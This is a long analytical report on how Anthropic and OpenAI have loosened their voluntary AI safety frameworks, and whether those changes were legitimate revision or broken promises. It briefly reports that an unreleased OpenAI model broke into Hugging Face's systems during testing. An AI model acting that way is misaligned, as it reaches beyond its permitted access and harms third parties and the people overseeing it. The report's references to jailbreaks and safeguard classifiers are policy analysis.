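# When loosening an AI safety commitment is legitimate revision and when it is backsliding

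## What AI developers committed to and what has been loosened

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test those models for severe dangers and what they will do about the dangers they find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that had a framework by early 2026, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

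The frameworks are voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require similar documents, but Anthropic and OpenAI comply with those laws through separate papers, and each company can still amend its original framework as it chooses. Both have amended theirs so that they are required to do less than before. This report calls such a change a loosening, whether or not it was justified. A loosening may correct a requirement that was badly set from the start or remove one that had become inconvenient, and people who agree on all the facts about a change still disagree about which it was.

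### How an if-then commitment works

A framework relies mainly on if-then commitments, in which the developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have it.

Biological weapons are the best-developed case of an if-then commitment. The "if" is a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer runs tests meant to show whether a given model has reached it. The "then" is a set of safeguards. Anthropic called its sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and gave stricter sets higher numbers. ASL-3, the set for this threshold, includes classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers,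 controls on who may bypass those classifiers, bounties for outsiders who find ways round them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run the model).

The last part, the pause commitment, is the most burdensome for the developer. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or withholds release until they are.

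In practice, evaluation results have not been clear. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and describes its approach to such uncertain cases as precautionary. It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them later.

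The developer writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and amends the policy that contains them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the text takes effect, but it need not give earlier notice. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

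### Breach, revision, escape and lapse

If a developer has promised to test its models every three months and waits five months while that commitment is in force, it has breached the commitment.

If a company committed to testing every three months first changes the interval to six through its own amendment procedure, it has revised the commitment, and a test after five months then complies. Anthropic made a similar revision in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company moved its comprehensive assessments from every three months' worth of accumulated improvements to every six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

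An escape clause is a provision in a policy that lets the developer depart from a rule in stated circumstances. Before February 2026, the RSP had one in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company that relied on such a footnote would be doing less than the main text required, without breaking or changing the policy.

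An unannounced lapse is harder to see. The developer in the example stops running its quarterly tests, leaves the commitment in the document and tells nobody. Strictly speaking, this is also a breach, but outsiders have no event to react to, and no one at the company has had to give a reason for stopping.

RSP 3.0, the change that dominates the debate, was a revision. Anthropic changed the text through its own procedure and published it with an explanation. By its account, it did so before its models had reached the higher levels at issue. But Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without a stated reason.

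### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, describes the September 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could do catastrophic damage until Anthropic had measures in place to keep risks "below acceptable levels". On a plain reading, Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but people disagree about how firm this commitment was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls it an "implied" commitment to pause, while Williams and Freund note that others think it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

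Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that language. It instead lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, alongside those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on where competitors stand.

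The practical difference is clearest in security. RAND, an American research institute, has graded the protection of model weights by security level. Level 4 would protect against theft by state-level attackers, and RAND judges Level 5 not currently possible. Under the old RSP, Anthropic was to reach a counterpart to Level 4, the ASL-4 security standard, on its own as its models grew more capable. In version 3.0, Level 4 appears only in the industry column.

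Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place and has committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to the update was negative, give this some weight. They say the change is in the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a demanding level and could drop below it if competitors had not matched it, whereas it now starts from a lower level and moves up if others do or if it has a clear lead.

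Version 3.0 also considerably raised the threshold for models that can do AI research. Under the old text, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Here too, Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety at that point but does not promise to make one itself.

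Anthropic also added commitments. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report must assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions.

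The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", though it will grade its own progress and "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has missed it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of its bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, which is also the company's own assessment.

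### The frameworks as they now stand

Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since February, tightening it in some places and loosening it in others. Version 3.1, in April, reworked the AI-research threshold and added a statement that the company may consider pausing even when no commitment requires it. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but cuts the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

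Version 3.4 also adjusted the AI-research threshold again. Anthropic now counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace unchanged.

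Version 3.4 appears to have still been in force in mid-November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, quoted that version on 12 November and reported finding nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the August Risk Report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive described further voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026).

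The article reports that the threshold has been met, quoting a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it determined this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its newest released model that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast, but outsiders can check very little of the forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the unredacted August report and calculated from its figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not met the threshold by mid-July.

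If Zinner quotes the filing correctly, the table's two columns already apply. Anthropic has said that at this threshold it will keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, systematically test its models' behaviour, fund ambitious security research and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Security at roughly RAND Level 4 is in the other column, not among the things Anthropic has said it will do.

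OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a second version that April. Under the second version, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new statement about what OpenAI might do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

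*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the replacement. The replacement will not necessarily be looser, since alongside the announcement OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computation.

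The table lists the main loosenings at the two companies. Each is a revision in the sense given above.

| Date | Framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic RSP 2.0 | Comprehensive assessments moved from a three-month to a six-month interval |
| October 2024 | Anthropic RSP 2.0 | The escape clause widened from an "extreme emergency" to a competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
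| April 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | Persuasion left the list of tracked risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic RSP 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.0 | The general pause commitment went |
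| February 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.0 | Security at RAND Level 4 became a recommendation to the industry |
| July 2026 | Anthropic RSP 3.4 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff |

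## What a commitment is when its author may change it

Every version of the RSP has allowed Anthropic to amend it, so dropping the pause commitment did not break the policy's rules. Many people still called it a broken promise. They may be right, because "commitment" can mean several kinds of statement, and whether a change wrongs anyone depends on which kind the developer made.

### Five ways to read one sentence

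Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We will not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until our safeguards are ready."

A commitment that its author may change could be a forecast, a report of what the developer expects to happen. Revising a forecast wrongs nobody. The developer may lose some credibility as a forecaster, and people who planned around the old estimate have to plan again, but they have a complaint only if the estimate was careless or dishonest when it was made.

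A commitment could instead be a statement of intention, in which the developer tells people how it has decided to behave for now. Anyone may change such an intention for a good reason without asking permission. But the developer owes its audience sincerity when it makes the statement and, if it knows that some of them are making plans based on it, a warning when it changes course.

A standing policy is firmer, because it covers all cases of a certain kind and the developer's staff must follow it until someone with the authority to amend it does so. Amending it takes work inside the company, since teams have organised themselves around the old rule, and outsiders lose a standard for judging the company's conduct. The company does not wrong them if it follows its own amendment procedure, but it does if it leaves the rule in print and quietly ignores it.

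A promise gives another person, the promisee, a claim on the developer. Breaking the promise wrongs that person even if no harm follows.

Finally, the sentence could be a precommitment, an act by which people remove or penalise their own later options. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. A dieter might instead penalise herself by giving a friend money to keep if she gives up the diet. If she does, she loses the money but does not wrong the friend, who is better off.

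Soon after version 3.0 appeared, people were arguing over which of these words to use. Zvi Mowshowitz's critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces one such exchange. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company "is committed" to reporting on its more capable internal models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had just disowned the usual social meaning of a commitment and should say it was "intending" to do so. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy". Mowshowitz preferred "intending", but one of his readers suggested "Anthropic's policy is to do X", reasoning that publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention and still leaves room for change. The reader's wording fits version 3.0 best, because Anthropic's board has to approve any amendment and the company has to publish it, while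 an intention can be dropped without either step.

### What a promise gives the promisee

Philosophers disagree about why breaking a promise wrongs someone, and their answers have different consequences for a document its author can amend.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases the duty to keep a promise on expectations. Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be assured of it and meaning to assure him, and each knows that the other knows all this. Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has a special justification. Scanlon also describes weaker duties that hold without a promise. People must take care not to create false expectations that will cause others serious loss, and if they have created them, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough to meet these weaker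 duties, but it is not enough to keep a promise. If Ann has promised Ben a lift to the airport, telling him the day before that she will not come is better than failing to turn up, but she has still broken her word.

On this account, a commitment depends on what the developer led people to expect. The evidence for that includes both the printed text and what staff said in interviews, on forums and to job candidates.

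David Owens and Seana Shiffrin both explain promises in terms of authority. In *A Simple Theory of Promising* (2006), Owens argues that people have an interest in having a say over what others do, separate from their interest in knowing what others will do. A promise serves the first interest, and can bind even when the promisee doubts that the promisor will perform. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2008), Shiffrin describes a promisor as transferring her right to act otherwise to the promisee, who alone can hand it back. A developer that keeps the power to release itself from a commitment has therefore transferred nothing. Hobbes similarly argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who can repeal the laws at will is not bound by them, because someone bound only to himself is not bound. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the promisor keeps this kind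 of power over it.

The two accounts differ on whether Anthropic could break a promise to people who never believed the RSP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote after the change that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic did not break a promise to Yudkowsky, because it never succeeded in assuring him of anything. On Owens's account, if Anthropic gave the public a right to insist on a pause, Yudkowsky held that right too, even though he didn't believe the RSP.

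### Who could release the developer

Unlike an ordinary promise, Anthropic's RSP was addressed to nobody in particular, but its critics name several groups that might have a claim. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, gave Thomas a list, which Mowshowitz reprints. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they proved to be, and had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. He thought it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that the company had also used them with investors.

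Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. On regulation, he said the aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked, so that governments could more easily write them into law. He declined to discuss fundraising.

If the promise was made to employees, they could in principle have released the company from it, but each could speak only for herself, and some have since left. Policymakers who chose a lighter approach because of the RSP would have needed some public act to release Anthropic on behalf of the people they represent. The public, who would bear the risk, can consent only through a government. In practice, Anthropic's own board released the company from the pause commitment. The board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which looks like a natural stand-in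 for the public, before changing the policy, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent.

So on the authority account, the published policy alone was not a promise to pause. It may have contained a smaller promise to follow whatever text is in force and to change that text only openly and by the stated procedure. Thomas appears to have something like this in mind when he says that Anthropic keeps to its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly when it fails to. He thinks it is a mistake to read such policies as permanent commitments. An unannounced lapse would still break the smaller promise, even though a published revision would not.

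Few of the critics say that Anthropic should have kept the old policy just because it had said it would. Habryka thinks the RSP was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but also that the company should answer for breaking its word. These views are consistent, because both philosophical accounts allow that someone can be justified in breaking a promise and still have broken it, and may then owe the promisee something. Defenders of version 3.0 who show that a unilateral pause would have done no good have addressed what Anthropic should do now, but not whether it owes anything for abandoning the old policy.

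### Was there a mast?

A precommitment needs an external constraint, but it does not need a promisee. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), requires that people who bind themselves set some process going in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count. Ulysses is held by ropes and by a crew with orders to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic's board had no equivalent of that crew, because no outside body had the power to refuse an amendment.

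The RSP did carry a penalty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling showed how negotiators can gain by making concessions damaging to themselves. Union leaders, for example, stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders will look incompetent if they settle for much less than they demanded. Similarly, a company that publicly ties its reputation to a safety standard can damage that reputation by weakening the standard.

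Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 before joining Anthropic, describes the penalty similarly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal account of the revision. He writes that one goal was to make companies hurry to build safeguards because missing their own published standard would embarrass them. He says this never required ironclad commitments, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Mowshowitz agrees about the mechanism but objects to Karnofsky's conclusion. He thinks that public anger at a broken commitment was what enforced it, and that Karnofsky treats that anger as a further reason to stop making commitments.

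The penalty and the internal friction were both real. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. But Anthropic could bear the penalty and made the change, so the RSP was a precommitment of the weaker sort. How well such a penalty predicts a company's behaviour is a separate question from what kind of statement the company made.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that Anthropic had misunderstood the purpose of binding oneself. Another participant, apparently an Anthropic employee, had written that if AI companies ever paused, it would be because they thought pausing was a good idea anyway. The commenter compared this to a nuclear power that decides, after a first strike, not to retaliate because retaliation would now only do harm. Retaliation is always pointless once the strike has happened. The threat of it works by deterring the strike, and only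 if the other side believes that its opponent will not reconsider. The commenter was not sure that a credible commitment from Anthropic would have prevented the race between AI companies, but was sure that a commitment nobody believed could not have.

The nuclear analogy explains why a precommitment has no force if its author keeps the right to reconsider it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had a good precommitment available. A nuclear threat deters because the enemy fears retaliation, whereas a competitor has little reason to fear that Anthropic will stop.

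### What Anthropic's staff told people

In his comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to a mast. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding, which many of them disputed, that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. They said the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold Anthropic accountable to the policy's thresholds. Some told him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not.

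Most of these conversations were private. The public evidence Habryka relies on is a 2023 exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had championed such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the critic could not have read it. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he called the conditions "very clear" and pointed to the pause commitment, in bold on the second page. He added that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause.

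Habryka doubted this at the time. He argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it wished, so he could not see how they would ever force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that the commitment to pause was fairly weak, but maintained that Anthropic had made one. They set up a prediction market on whether the policy would lead to a pause, and by April 2026 its price had fallen to about zero.

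After version 3.0, Hubinger offered a narrower reading of his 2023 comments. He said he had been answering a claim that the policy did not state its conditions by pointing out that it did, and that he had not addressed whether Anthropic might later change them. He also said that people should now put less weight on the original case for RSPs, because that case had always depended on governments turning RSPs into regulation.

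Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a LessWrong user worries that the site might share her private messages with third parties, and he tells her scornfully that the privacy policy plainly commits the site never to do so. A week later he changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and shares her messages. When she protests, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time. Habryka also pointed out that the market he and Hubinger had set up made no exception for Anthropic rewriting its commitments.

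Habryka has the stronger argument. The critic asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, a question about conduct, and Hubinger answered by quoting a rule. That is a good answer only if the rule will still be in place when the time comes. Hubinger's narrower reading is possible, since nearly everything he cited came from the document, and Thomas also thinks Habryka took the comment out of context. Robert Long, another participant, considered the disagreement partly semantic but thought the word "commitment" carried an obligation. Having used that word, Hubinger should have fought the change or acknowledged that Anthropic had decided to break its commitment.

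Thomas also conceded that no version of the RSP was "particularly clear" about how to read the word "commitment", how to interpret one in a document that people expected to change, or what was at stake in violating one. Anthropic had no secret internal version that settled these questions. Staff relied on the authors' intentions, something like case law, and their own sense of what was reasonable. Even so, he said, the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as much more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and counted himself among those responsible.

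Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself not to change course, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He maintains that his own position has not changed. Another commenter challenged this by pointing to his report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky replied that in his past writing he had always looked to government policy for impact and had generally discussed escape clauses. The report does suggest one, for use when a developer outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent. But Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it adopted the RSP, so his consistency is evidence of what one of the idea's originators intended, not of what the company led people to believe.

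He also asks for specifics, saying he has seen little about who promised what to whom, or who made important plans because of a promise. The request is fair, and the reports of private conversations don't fully meet it. Anthropic's own publications partly do, since they contributed to the impression along with employees' loose talk. When the company introduced a more flexible RSP in October 2024, its announcement, copied in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, referred to "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 as an update to "the voluntary framework we use". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader would rely much more on a commitment than on a voluntary framework. The new policy still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

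### Two invented cases

Imagine a developer, Northgate, whose safety framework opens with a notice that the board may change any part of it, including the rule on pausing, by publishing a new version. Its recruiters explain the notice to every candidate, and its chief executive repeats it to legislators. Mara joins as a researcher, and two years later the board deletes the rule on pausing.

Northgate has not broken a promise to Mara. She has no claim on Scanlon's account, because Northgate never assured her that the rule would last. She also has no claim on Owens's or Shiffrin's account, because Northgate kept the power to waive the rule. She can still think the decision reckless. If Northgate later releases a model that endangers people, it wrongs them whether or not it ever published a framework.

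A second developer, Southgate, prints the same notice on its last page. Mara asks the recruiter what it means. He tells her that it is there for technical corrections, that Southgate would stop before it released an unsafe model, and that she should hold the company to that. She turns down another offer and joins, and the board then deletes the rule.

On Scanlon's account, Southgate has probably broken a promise. Mara wanted an assurance, and the recruiter set out to give her one and explained away the only text that would have warned her. Even if a recruiter cannot bind the board, as the company might reply, Southgate failed at least in its duty not to let people form harmful false expectations if its managers knew that staff were talking like this and let them continue. It is harder to say whether the recruiter also gave Mara authority, as Owens and Shiffrin require. An assurance about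 the future would not give her that authority, but an invitation to hold the company to its word comes closer, and Habryka reports that Anthropic's staff gave him one. A stranger who read only Southgate's published framework has no such claim, so the same amendment can break a promise to one person and not to another.

Anthropic's case lies between these two. The RSP let Anthropic amend it, and critics knew this, but people disagreed about how much Anthropic could change. A commenter called aysja wrote to Karnofsky that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure altogether. Karnofsky answered that he would never have agreed that only the details would change, and that other projects of his had ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch. Mowshowitz adds that the first version implied a much higher bar for changing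 commitments than Anthropic eventually applied. If someone joined Anthropic in 2023 knowing that it could amend the RSP, and its staff had encouraged them to believe that this meant adjusting the safeguards, their position was closer to Mara's at Southgate than at Northgate.

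## The argument for treating safety frameworks as living documents

Anthropic says it always planned the RSP as a "living document" that would change as models became more capable. Karnofsky thought of the original as a first version, and it has frustrated him to see people treat it as a "sacred cow". Both rely on an argument that would apply to any developer's safety framework:

1. Developers wrote the first frameworks knowing little about the models they would later build.
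2. Some of the requirements they wrote will therefore turn out to be wrong.
3. A wrong requirement that is hard to change does harm. It diverts effort from more useful safety work, encourages staff to satisfy the wording and neglect the purpose, and gives the company a reason to underrate its own models.
4. The developer should therefore correct the requirement, even if that means requiring less.

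If the argument works, some loosenings are recalibrations, meaning the old requirement was not serving its safety purpose or the developer could not meet it. Anthropic supplies most of the support for the first two premises. The third comes mainly from Karnofsky, who began advising the company on the RSP about a year after it adopted the policy. Williams and Freund largely agree with Anthropic's reasons and do not expect any current framework to remain fit for purpose as models improve.

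### Thresholds that tests could not settle

The first premise is easy to accept. Anthropic points out that in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. Karnofsky adds that anyone inventing a new kind of risk management should expect it to change dramatically.

Anthropic's main example of a mistake is the capability threshold itself. In 2023, it planned to use the results of its threshold tests to persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too, which depended on outsiders finding the results convincing. Karnofsky now thinks it was wrong to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

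Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under version 3.0, gives the figures for biology. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, while those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The ratio was 2.53, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for ASL-3 safeguards. A score of 70 per cent would have reached the threshold and is within the margin, so the result doesn't settle whether the threshold was reached. Every participant also made critical errors. On two long virology tasks, however, Anthropic's models scored about 0.9 against a threshold of 0.8, and on a multiple-choice virology test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, more than double the human experts' 22 per cent.

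Anthropic gives three reasons why it cannot turn such scores into a level of danger. It does not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning practical skill learned at the laboratory bench and hard to get from a text. And the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same difficulty across eight companies. Models had quickly reached the top of the published benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill, but the benchmarks left out so much of real laboratory work that Epoch could not be sure what the high scores implied.

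### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested tacit knowledge more directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received instructions on how to do the tasks.

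Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and generally got further through each task. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

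The result was much clearer for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

Anthropic has not named the "extensive wet-lab trial" that it supported and found ambiguous. It may be this one, but that is a guess. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, was among the funders, and the trial's dates fit Anthropic's complaint that stronger models appear before such studies finish. But Karnofsky described the results of a large randomised trial as "forthcoming" six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* does not list the trial in its table of biological evidence.

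According to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors, the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But benchmarks can no longer rule out danger because models outscore experts on most of them, and trials are too slow to replace them. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

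The second premise therefore holds for capability thresholds. Anthropic expected its tests to show when a model had become dangerous, and in biology they did not.

### Does ignorance favour looser rules?

The ASL-3 requirement worked even though the test results were ambiguous, because Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution. The plan also relied on persuading others to act, and that part failed because Anthropic's uncertainty weakened its case. A rule that requires safeguards until a developer can rule out the danger protects people even when the developer cannot tell how dangerous its model is. METR's post similarly recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

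Karnofsky's reply is about the harm a mistaken rule can do. The ASL-3 safeguards were manageable for Anthropic, but he thinks the higher levels would have required it to pause, perhaps for years, because he sees no quick way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves. He also expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm while other developers carried on. He concludes that the less confident a developer is that it can write a good commitment, the more it should worry about binding itself to a bad one.

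This is a serious argument against promising to pause, but it depends mostly on his beliefs about competitors and about what security is feasible. A developer with the same uncertainty but no rivals would have good reason to stop and learn more. Uncertainty also gives no reason to expect that all of a framework's mistakes make it too strict. If a company reviewed its rules and found only some that were too demanding, outsiders would be right to wonder how hard it had looked for rules that were too lax. Anthropic has not done that, because it has tightened some provisions since February, including those on outside review.

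### Targets that helped and targets that did not

Karnofsky thinks some requirements did a great deal of good, and he uses them to explain what was wrong with the rest. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers behind this resistance largely because of pressure from the ASL-3 standard, but much of the work fell to other people in the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decide who should be exempt. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. The people involved had different managers and priorities, and a published goal that the leadership supported got them to cooperate.

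Even this success had a large gap. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on the August 2026 Risk Report, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, which roughly 50,000 people could access. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics was worth the effort it took.

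Karnofsky describes the effect on security as mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy the very large files that hold a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from routine improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks that aim was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier version of the standard, which excludes those employees, even without the data limits.

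Preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the earlier work, and its goals felt "daunting and abstract" to Karnofsky. Anthropic could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to a 5-kilometre race, which he would run faster if he aimed for a personal record than for the world record.

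The contrast is good evidence that achievable targets help, but it does not show that difficulty was the problem with the later ones. The ASL-3 deployment target was specific as well as achievable, whereas Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, and staff may have lacked direction because the goal was vague. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It could also have written a definition that was hard to meet but precise. Staff would then have known what to work on, though Anthropic would still have had to decide what to do if it fell short.

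There is less evidence that the old rules led people to follow the letter of the rules rather than their purpose. Karnofsky presents this more as a danger of unreasonable requirements than as something he saw at Anthropic. The closest documented case is the rush created by the three-month testing interval. Anthropic corrected that in October 2024 by changing one number, and did not change the pause commitment.

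### A company judging its own thresholds

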